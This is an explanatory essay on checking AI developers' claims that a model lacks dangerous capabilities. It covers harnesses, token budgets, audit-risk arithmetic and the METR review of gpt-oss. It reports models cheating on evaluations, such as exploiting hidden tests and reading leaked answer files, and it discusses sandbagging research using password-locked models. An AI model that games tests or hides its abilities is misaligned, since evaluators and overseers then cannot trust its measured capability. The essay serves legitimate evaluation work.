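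Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computation on each question. On a multiple-choice biology test, they took the most common of several answers, and accuracy did not improve. This is weak evidence against other uses of extra computation, because voting cannot help when the most common answer is wrong. On the professional hacking puzzles, they fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this number of attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

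### What METR and the other reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account before publication.

Each recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits kept the review practical before a release, but they also excluded slower work, however important. A large new study of human experts, for example, might well have taken longer.

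OpenAI first gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini. It also held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. The draft's preliminary results also came from o4-mini, so the reviewers could judge the planned method but could not yet check the gpt-oss runs for faults. However, they saw the plan while OpenAI could still change it, which is when the Frontier Model Forum considers such reviews most valuable.

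METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation, six were about additional tests, one was about mitigation and three were requests for other information. METR marked six of the 17 as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA, a test of protocol troubleshooting, for robustness | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran all the models |
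| Fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with errors inserted by o3 |
| Plot scores against computing budget for biology and cybersecurity | METR credits a plot for one test, and the paper also has curves for the hacking puzzles |
| State the computing power, skill and data assumed for low-resource attackers | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
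| Publish and justify clear criteria for High capability | Explained why it kept ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as adopted, including five of the six urgent ones. The difference may come from the request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partly addressed.

The model card's totals are harder to reconcile. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, 12 of them urgent, and says it acted on 11, including nine urgent ones. If METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, the other reviewers would have made five and marked six as urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI presumably merged some recommendations or labeled them differently. The number adopted is a poor measure of a review, because one unanswered question about a threshold can matter more than several improvements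 to the paper.

### One test and an unpublished threshold

OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR thought that a model's classification might depend heavily on that test. The reassurance about gpt-oss also depended on it, because OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3.

OpenAI's version of the test has 108 questions. Each presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error and the failed experiment that results, and the model must say how to fix the procedure. Correcting an earlier version made the inability claim easier to support, because that version had overstated performance. The correction was probably right, but an evaluator should take particular care in checking corrections that support the developer's claim. OpenAI also built a similar test from protocols that experts had used and that were not available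 online. Every model OpenAI tested on it, including o3, scored below the 80th percentile of human experts, so the claim no longer rested on ProtocolQA alone.

One urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying the test measured something its other tests did not. That argument is reasonable, but ProtocolQA was also the only original test on which o3 fell short of the experts.

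It is also unclear which experts a model has to beat. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model in the card beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. The models therefore look dangerous only when judged against the individual expert. For ProtocolQA, the card calls 54% the consensus baseline, while the paper gives the same figure as the 80th percentile.

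Published thresholds would have settled much of this. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR suggests that developers could at least show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

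Without the thresholds, METR could tell whether OpenAI had improved its measurements, but not whether the results justified classifying the model as below High. OpenAI had asked METR to judge only whether the threshold justifications were clear and rested on well-elicited evidence, not whether they were valid.

### What a review of the method can establish

The gpt-oss review led to more relevant training data, a cleaner test and a clearer account of refusals, so readers have better reason to trust the final scores than the draft ones. A review can also show that a developer tried the obvious methods competently.

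But no review of this kind can show that an untried method would have failed. In the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss often misjudged how long its tools would run, struggled to use them correctly or gave up too early on promising approaches. A better harness might fix some of that. Wallace and colleagues concede that their harnesses were basic, and they cite studies in which more elaborate ones that track progress and hand out subtasks improved performance. They did have the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none of their extra methods for cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. One reviewer urgently recommended using similar scaffolding in all the tests, including biology. OpenAI declined because it expected little further gain. It may have been right, but reviewing the experiments it ran could not settle that.

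OpenAI's threat model also did not cover attackers who use a version of the model that someone else has improved. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result, which someone with far fewer resources could then use. METR was not asked to assess this scenario.

OpenAI nevertheless had good reasons to ask for a review instead of an independent repetition. As OpenAI points out, the work required infrastructure and expertise that few outsiders have. Few nonprofits could spend millions of dollars on computing to repeat one experiment. A cheaper attempt could even mislead, because poor fine-tuning would give a low score that seemed to confirm the developer's claim.

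The developer often knows its model best, too. OpenAI warns that the gpt-oss models need a special conversation format to perform at their best. In long conversations, for instance, the user should remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. An outsider who got this wrong could easily mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

Most of the expense is in training the dangerous version, and outsiders can test that version without training it again. SecureBio tested the version fine-tuned for biology, using its own benchmarks, design tasks and manual probing, and found it less reliable than o3 overall. The card mentions no similar outside test of the version trained for hacking. Evaluators with access to that version could have tried a better harness on it, which was one of the main things the review left open.

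## Build an independent estimate

An evaluator can find out whether a better harness would raise a model's score only by running the model in one. This is the independent estimate, the second audit approach in AS 2501. It can reveal a method that is missing from the developer's records because the developer never tried it. But the evaluator may elicit the model's capabilities less well than the developer did, and then its low score will seem to confirm that the model is incapable.

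### What auditors must do with their own figure

The PCAOB lets auditors use their own methods, data and assumptions for all or part of an estimate. They need a reasonable basis for any method or assumption of their own. If they take data from a third party, they must evaluate whether it is relevant and reliable.

An auditor's own estimate can be wrong even though it is independent. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, has adopted the rule in ISA 540 that the same checks apply whether the methods, assumptions and data come from management or the auditor. In March 2026, the outside evaluator METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its published time horizons, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

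The guidance in ISA 540 lists several ways for an auditor to make an independent estimate, and most of them work for AI. An auditor can use a different computational model from the company's, just as an evaluator can use a different harness from the developer's. An auditor can also keep the company's model and change its assumptions. Similarly, an evaluator can keep the developer's harness and change the prompts or the token budget. Both can hire specialists or compare similar cases. METR made such a comparison when it relied on the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. Relying on a trend takes little work, but it works worst for a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind an evaluator most needs to catch.

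The standard also allows an evaluator to estimate only the part that creates the risk. For an inability claim, an evaluator with little time could rerun just the tasks the model failed, because genuine successes already count against the claim.

An auditor who gives a range does not need evidence for every value in it, because evidence that both ends are reasonable also supports the values between them. METR's best estimate of the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is nearly five times the bottom, but readers can see how far off the best estimate might be.

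Auditors must also consider whether they can make the estimate without taking over management's responsibilities. An evaluator could have the same problem if the developer adopted the evaluator's harness for the next published score, because the evaluator would then be checking its own work.

### How much the budget changes a score

The best evidence on token budgets comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks with unusually large budgets. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when their context filled up, the harness replaced earlier work with a summary. The team also analyzed existing results from two cybersecurity tests.

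The table gives the average gains on the five main benchmarks. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
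| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column puts TerminalBench's small gain of 1.3 points in context. The budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it appears in the table because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied a lot between models.

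Hacking tests are among the most sensitive to the token budget. All ten models that AISI ran on its hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the two that had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. The continued improvement in the other models is consistent with the gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites for a tenfold budget increase on AISI's cyber range.

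A small token budget rules out the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the best current models can complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

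Cost is often a weak reason to stop an evaluation early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold.

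These gains may not carry over to other fields, and they depend partly on whether the model gets feedback on which answers are correct. The model had this feedback in the hacking tests. McFadyen and colleagues tried both conditions on Humanity's Last Exam, and the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. An evaluator should give the model feedback if the real attacker would have it. Someone breaking into a server usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following a model's laboratory advice may not know for weeks.

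### How much the harness changes it

The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. OpenAI cites GPT-5.5's better results with compaction. It also cites HAL, a project that tests AI agents, where switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, changed both measured performance and cost on one benchmark.

METR (2026) found much less difference when it compared developers' harnesses with its own. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate them. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

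Neither developer's harness clearly beat the one METR compared it with. METR resampled its results to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it raised the token limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

METR's result is reassuring about its own harnesses, but it covers only two models, both older than GPT-5.5. METR also ran GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex harness better. The METR researcher doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller increase could matter for a model close to a threshold.

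The transcripts also showed problems that were not visible in the average scores. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan until the last step, then submitted the result instead of starting again. METR's scoring code had also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

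### What to do about cheating

A model that cheats can look much more capable than it is. Cheating roughly doubled METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, and the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted the cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator should therefore decide how to handle cheating before seeing the scores.

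METR normally marks cheating as failure. This makes sense when comparing models, because a model shouldn't gain from a faulty test. But it can make an inability claim too easy to support, since a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids this mistake but can remove the most useful data. With Sol, it left METR with no results for several informative long tasks.

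When a model cheats on a task, the best solution is usually to close the loophole and run the task again. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may also help. If the evaluator can't repeat the task, it should report two scores, one counting cheating as success and the other counting it as failure.

When a model cheats on a hacking test, the cheating may show some of the skill that the developer says the model lacks, so an evaluator should record it separately. Sol, for example, packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

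### Whose harness to use

An evaluator that uses only its own harness may miss abilities that the developer knows how to draw out, but if it uses only the developer's harness, it will miss whatever the developer overlooked. When the developer claims that a model can't do something, either mistake makes the model look safer than it is.

OpenAI's request that evaluators run at least a baseline in Codex sets a sensible minimum, but evaluators with little time may run only that baseline. Codex users usually check the work as it progresses, whereas capability tests often run unattended. METR's GPT-5 result gives no reason to think that Codex draws out more capability in unattended runs than a general-purpose harness does.

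METR uses a fixed set of harnesses so that it can compare models. Before the main test, it tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable harness from the fixed set, which may be Codex or Claude Code.

So an evaluator can satisfy OpenAI's request and still use its own harness. For an inability claim, it should run both and give most weight to the highest valid score. METR similarly recommended in its 2024 elicitation guidelines that evaluators with several versions of a harness use the one that performs best.

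The second harness should differ substantially from the first. METR describes Codex as similar to ReAct, since both run a simple loop of actions. If a model fails a task in one, failing in the other adds less evidence that it can't do the task than failing in a harness such as Triframe, which makes the model compare several options before it acts.

### A procedure with two harnesses

1. Fix everything except the harness. Both harnesses should run the same checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same scoring and number of attempts. The checkpoint matters because even a later version of the same model can do much better. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model in AISI's tests to complete the cyber range Cooling Tower. The evaluator should tune its harness on separate practice tasks, as AISI does according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

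2. Reproduce the developer's score. Run the developer's harness with the developer's settings. If the score is clearly different, find out why before going further, because the same fault could distort every later comparison.

3. Run the second harness with the same budget. Count all the tokens, including those that helper models use. Triframe's advisers and raters, for example, use tokens that ReAct does not.

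4. Read the transcripts. Start with tasks where one harness did much better than the other, as METR did. METR's 2024 guidelines call a failure "spurious" if it comes from something easy to fix, such as a bug or a refusal. Fix these failures and rerun the tasks. If the corrections make the total score much lower, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, so an outsider should check them.

5. Raise the budget in both harnesses until the scores level off. If one harness needs more tokens than the other, a single fixed budget could make it look worse than it is.

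6. Explain the difference. Move one feature at a time from the better harness to the other and rerun a sample of tasks. If compaction accounts for most of the gap, the developer's harness was probably losing information during long runs.

7. Report a range, with the budget and harness behind each end.

For step 5, McFadyen and colleagues offer a numerical test. They subtract the score at half the token budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301. The result is the improvement in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth weak if it is below 1. A model that rose from 50% to 52% over the last doubling would be improving at about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the evaluator should keep raising the token budget.

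The test is strict for a small set of tasks. If there are 100 tasks, each scored as solved or unsolved, one extra success over the last doubling gives a rate of 3.3. The score therefore passes only if it doesn't rise at all, which could also happen by luck. Repeating the runs or adding another doubling makes luck a less likely explanation.

The evaluator can estimate the model's success rate at several budgets from one set of runs at the largest budget, by noting when each success occurred and counting those that came within each smaller budget. METR draws its curves this way, as do McFadyen and colleagues. However, if the harness tells the model how many tokens remain, the model may pace itself differently with a large budget, so the evaluator should also run the model with at least one smaller budget to check the estimate.

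The work is affordable for many evaluators but slow. Running 100 tasks five times in each of two harnesses takes 1,000 runs, which would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average for hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. The cost can rise quickly, since AISI says some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. METR says that about 1,000 runs should take a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. An evaluator with ten business days of access, as METR had for Mythos 5.1, would have little time to repeat the process.

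### A worked example

In the invented case from the earlier sections, the developer claims that its model solves fewer than 50 of 100 hacking tasks with 20 million tokens per task. It reported 38 solved, and human markers found three more that had been wrongly marked as failures, bringing the total to 41. The evaluator now runs both the developer's harness and its own, which has better memory, at several token budgets. All scores below are corrected.

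| Tokens per task | Developer's harness | Evaluator's harness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 41 | 47 |
| 40 million | 45 | 52 |
| 80 million | 47 | 54 |
| 160 million | 47 | 54 |

Both scores level off at 80 million tokens, but on opposite sides of the threshold. Extrapolating from the developer's own results suggested that its harness would score 50 at that budget. It scored 47, which shows the risk of relying on a projection instead of running the test.

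The result also depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. At 80 million tokens, the evaluator's harness first scored 58, but in nine of the tasks counted as solved, the model had read a leaked answer file. Counting all nine as failures would have reduced the score to 49, just below the threshold. Instead, the evaluator deleted the file and reran the nine tasks. The model solved five of them without cheating, which brought the score to 54.

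Next, the evaluator adds its own memory system to the developer's harness, and the score at 80 million tokens rises from 47 to 52. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the developer's harness handles long tasks. Averaging the original 47 and 54 would make no sense, because the lower score mainly reflects a fault that an attacker could fix.

To set the range, the evaluator has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. With 20 million tokens, the model solves 47 tasks in the better harness, so the developer's claim is still true as worded. But few serious attackers would stop there to save a few dollars, so the evaluator starts its range at 52, the score with 40 million tokens. For the upper end, it compares the two harnesses task by task and finds that the developer's harness solved two tasks that the evaluator's never did. An attacker who ran both would solve 56, so the evaluator reports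 a range of 52 to 56.

The apprentices' average, which sets the threshold of 50, was uncertain (95% interval 44 to 56), so the evaluator can't conclude that the model is better than the apprentices. But the developer needed to show that the model is worse than the apprentices, and the developer's evidence no longer shows this.

### When the result is only a lower bound

A score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound. The same is true if the evaluator found a fault in the harness that it couldn't fix, or if relevant attackers could fine-tune the model but the evaluator couldn't. A test may also have too few hard tasks. METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable for this reason, and Sol's confidence interval reached 40 hours even with cheating counted as failure.

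A score that has leveled off may still be too low, because another method might raise it. On HealthBench, all six models leveled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, but allowing several submissions and counting the best one raised the success rate by 14.2 points. Some of that gain came from the generous scoring, since models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. But an attacker who could recognize the good answer would get the same benefit.

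McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that work on many benchmarks, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out. AISI wrote in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to approach what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. Sandbagging could also lower the scores in both harnesses.

A lower bound can still refute an inability claim. Once the invented model has legitimately solved 52 tasks on a budget that attackers can afford, the evaluator can reject a claim that it solves fewer than 50 without knowing whether it could solve 70. If the best score had been 47, the evaluator would still need to judge how likely it was that an untried method could add three more.

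## Work out how much a failed attempt proves

Simple arithmetic shows which failed attempts are strong evidence and which hardly matter. But an evaluator still has to judge how likely it is that an untried method would get a model over the threshold, because no formula gives that probability. Even for company accounts, IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* treats risk assessment as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. The probabilities in the examples below are invented.

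### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose a model tries 60 times to break into a test server and fails every time. If its chance of success on each try is p and the tries are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the evaluator can put a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the success rate per try. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives roughly the same bound.

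Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a financial auditor who checks 60 items and finds no departures from a company's control procedures may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate of departures exceeds 5%.

An attacker may be content with a success rate far below 5%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 74% chance of failing 60 times in a row, but a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. A serious attacker could afford that many tries at AISI's average cost for hacking tasks. The evaluator would need about 600 straight failures to bring the upper bound down to 0.5%.

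Spreading the tries over many tasks can hide a narrow skill. If the model always solves one kind of task, which makes up 1% of a large pool, and never solves anything else, it has about a 55% chance of failing all 60 tasks in a random sample.

More tries don't help if the harness is bad. The PCAOB separates sampling risk, which comes from checking only some of the items, from nonsampling risk, which remains even if the auditor checks them all. For example, an auditor can ask a company's customers to confirm the debts in its books, but their replies won't reliably reveal debts the company never recorded. Similarly, if a harness loses the model's notes halfway through a task, the model may fail for the same reason in 6,000 attempts as in 60.

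### The chance that the harness is at fault

The detection power of a test is the chance that it shows a model to be over the threshold when the model is over it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold and uses a harness with 80% power. Suppose also that the test never shows a model to be over the threshold when it is below it, which is reasonable if people check the successes.

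Now imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of the 200 that are over the threshold, the harness reveals 160 and misses 40. The other 800 also give a null result, meaning a score below the threshold. So 40 of the 840 null results come from models that are over the threshold, which is 4.8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

P(over | null) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.84 = 4.8%

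The value of a second harness depends on how many of those 40 models it catches. If it is as powerful as the first and its misses are independent, it misses 20% of them, or 8 models, and the chance falls to 8/808, or 1.0%. If it shares every flaw of the first, it misses all 40 and the chance stays at 4.8%. If it misses 70% of them, or 28 models, the chance is 28/828, or 3.4%.

A null result proves less when the first harness is weak. With 40% power, the harness misses 120 of the 200 capable models, so after one null result the chance that a model is capable is still 120/920, or 13%.

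The starting chance matters too. The table repeats the calculation for an optimist who starts at 5% and a pessimist who starts at 50%.

| Null results | Over-threshold models missed | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harness with 40% power | 60% | 3.1% | 13.0% | 37.5% |
| One harness with 80% power | 20% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| The same, plus a rerun with every flaw shared | 20% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
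| The same, plus a harness that misses 70% of what the first missed | 14% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| Two independent harnesses with 80% power | 4% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.8% |

The optimist and the pessimist can agree on how often the tests miss a capability and still disagree about whether the model has it, because they started with different estimates. An evaluator should therefore report its estimate of the miss rate, so that readers can combine it with their own starting estimate.

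These calculations lose information by treating every score below the threshold as the same result. A near miss can be almost no evidence of inability, even when the harness has good detection power. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks and a model that is really over it has a 10% chance of scoring 45 to 49 in this harness and a 10% chance of scoring below 45. A model that is really below the threshold has a 10% chance of scoring 45 to 49 and a 90% chance of scoring lower. A score of 47 is then equally likely for both kinds of model, so the chance that the model is over the threshold stays at 20%. A score below 45 lowers that chance to 2.7%.

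### The audit risk model

Financial auditors combine probabilities in a similar way. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. It depends on three other risks. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it.

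An appendix to AS 2315 multiplies these risks together, with detection risk split in two:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the risk that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, and other relevant tests miss the error. TD is the same risk for detailed tests of individual items. Auditors can use the formula to plan their work. If they accept an audit risk of 5% and put inherent risk at 100%, control risk at 50% and AP at 30%, then TD can be as high as 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. Because the other checks will probably catch the error, the auditors can tolerate a one-in-three chance that the detailed tests miss it.

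For a capability estimate, inherent risk would be the chance that the developer's first score is materially too low. Control risk would be the chance that the developer's internal reviewers miss the error, and detection risk would be the chance that the evaluator misses it too. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 20%, the overall risk is their product, 4%.

But the multiplication works only if each risk is judged assuming the earlier checks have failed. The PCAOB defines AP and TD this way, although the same appendix later calls them "independent risks". Suppose the developer's reviewers missed the low score because they trusted a faulty harness, and the evaluator borrows that harness. The evaluator may normally miss only 20% of such errors, but it might miss 80% of the ones that got past the reviewers. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16%, four times the first answer. A dependency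 register helps because it shows which inputs the checks share.

Auditing researchers have long known about this problem. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, note that critics object to the model because multiplying the risks suggests they are independent. They asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases and found that assessments of inherent risk and control risk tended to rise together. They take this as a sign that auditors recognize the dependence and allow for it.

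Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), add that the same controls let more errors through at a company that makes more of them. They also point out that a single cause, such as aggressive management, can raise several risks at once. A developer in a hurry to release a model might both elicit it poorly and review the results too quickly.

Multiplying the risks also gives a slightly different probability from Bayes' rule. Before any testing, the chance that a model is over the threshold and the harness misses it is 20% × 20%, or 4%. After a null result, the chance that the model is over the threshold is 4.8%, because the result rules out the cases in which the harness would have caught it. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes a similar split between the multiplied "planned risk" model familiar in the United States and Britain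 and a Bayesian "posterior risk" model from Canada. An evaluator can use the product to decide how much testing to do, but should use Bayes' rule to interpret a null result.

The PCAOB assumes in a footnote to its appendix that nonsampling risk is negligible because audit firms have good quality controls. Assuming the same about elicitation would be a serious mistake, because using the wrong harness is a nonsampling problem, and probably the biggest one.

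### Tests that fail together

Using separate teams does not guarantee independent errors. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of a million tests. But different programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Separate teams building harnesses may also get stuck on the same problems, such as keeping a model on track over a long task.

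AI models that grade answers have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges made mistakes on the same questions. They converted a panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

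Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. In the newer study by Hossain and colleagues, three leading judges from different companies were 91–93% accurate, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Six leading judges were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones. Adding five weaker open-weight judges raised that to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes.

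If harnesses behave similarly, a second harness that is weaker but different can be more useful than a strong one that resembles the first. In the earlier example, a weaker but different harness that catches half of what the first missed lowers the chance from 4.8% to 2.4%, while a stronger but more similar one that catches 30% lowers it only to 3.4%.

An evaluator can roughly estimate how many solvable tasks both harnesses missed by comparing the tasks each one solved. In the invented hacking case from the previous section, the evaluator's harness solved 54 tasks and the developer's solved 47, of which 45 were the same. The developer's harness therefore solved 83% of the tasks that the evaluator's did. If it also solved 83% of the solvable tasks that the evaluator's harness missed, the two extra tasks it solved imply about 2.4 such tasks in all, so both harnesses missed only about 0.4 of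 a task. This estimate assumes that the two harnesses fail independently. Tasks that are hard for one are probably hard for the other, so the real number is likely to be higher.

It is very hard to prove independence by experiment when failures are rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA study by Butler and Finelli, reached this conclusion about separately written programs. To show that two harnesses jointly miss no more than 4% of over-threshold models, an evaluator would need about 74 models known to be over the threshold, which nobody is likely to have, and at least one harness would have to succeed on each one.

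### When elicitation limits the risk

An evaluator also needs a reason to believe that a harness has 80% power rather than 40%. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains what would justify that belief. It distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that use similar techniques for different purposes.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerous people could make a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a harness. It works if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try, and each terrorist would probably be less skilled than the team. If three testers failed after ten days, that would not support the same conclusion about a criminal group with months to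 work.

The limit also holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same, so the developer has to rerun the tests as elicitation methods improve. For an open-weight model, the testers would have to match the efforts of everyone who might improve it later, and Redwood thinks a developer probably can't match the whole research community.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses what the model itself might do when something in real use triggers behavior that the tests did not. The model may have underperformed deliberately, but Redwood also mentions models that have a lingering aversion to harmful tasks or that imitate humans when they could do better. The number of contractors is weak evidence about this risk, since the model might hold back with all of them.

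A developer could argue that such underperformance is unlikely. For the deliberate kind, it could show that the model can't work out how to underperform strategically, or that its scores follow the usual trends without suspicious gaps. Otherwise it has to show that fine-tuning would remove the underperformance, which requires three things:

- If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
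- The training penalizes underperformance.
- The penalty is enough to remove it.

The first condition can fail if, for example, a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing, and the only task the model holds back on, colluding with other models, is in the test half. Training then never addresses the problem. The second can fail if the people grading the work can't tell a weak answer from a strong one, or if the model could do better than the human examples it learns from. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so training them to work like humans might make them worse. The third can fail if the developer can get only a handful of examples and the model needs many more.

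### Measuring detection power

The most direct way to measure an elicitation method's power is to try it on models known to have a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They could then use the password to measure the full ability, and see how much of it fine-tuning recovered without the password.

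Fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the examples were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic trial. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to identify which ones did without knowing how the models were made. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting the models and examining their internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

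Yet one correct example of a task was enough to recover both models' full hidden performance on that task. The team had trouble with classification partly because training also improved some honest models. This matters much less for an inability claim, since the evaluator mainly wants to know how well the model can do, whatever held it back.

The trial also shows how Redwood's first condition can fail. One model hid only its hacking skill. The team ran out of time to train it on hacking tasks, and training it on other tasks revealed nothing, so the team classified it as honest.

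Training on one example succeeded two times out of two, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true power as low as 22%. An evaluator would need 14 successes in a row to support the 80% used in the examples above, and 59 to support 95%. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates, because they had a single team of testers and only ten models across a practice round and the final game, several of them honest.

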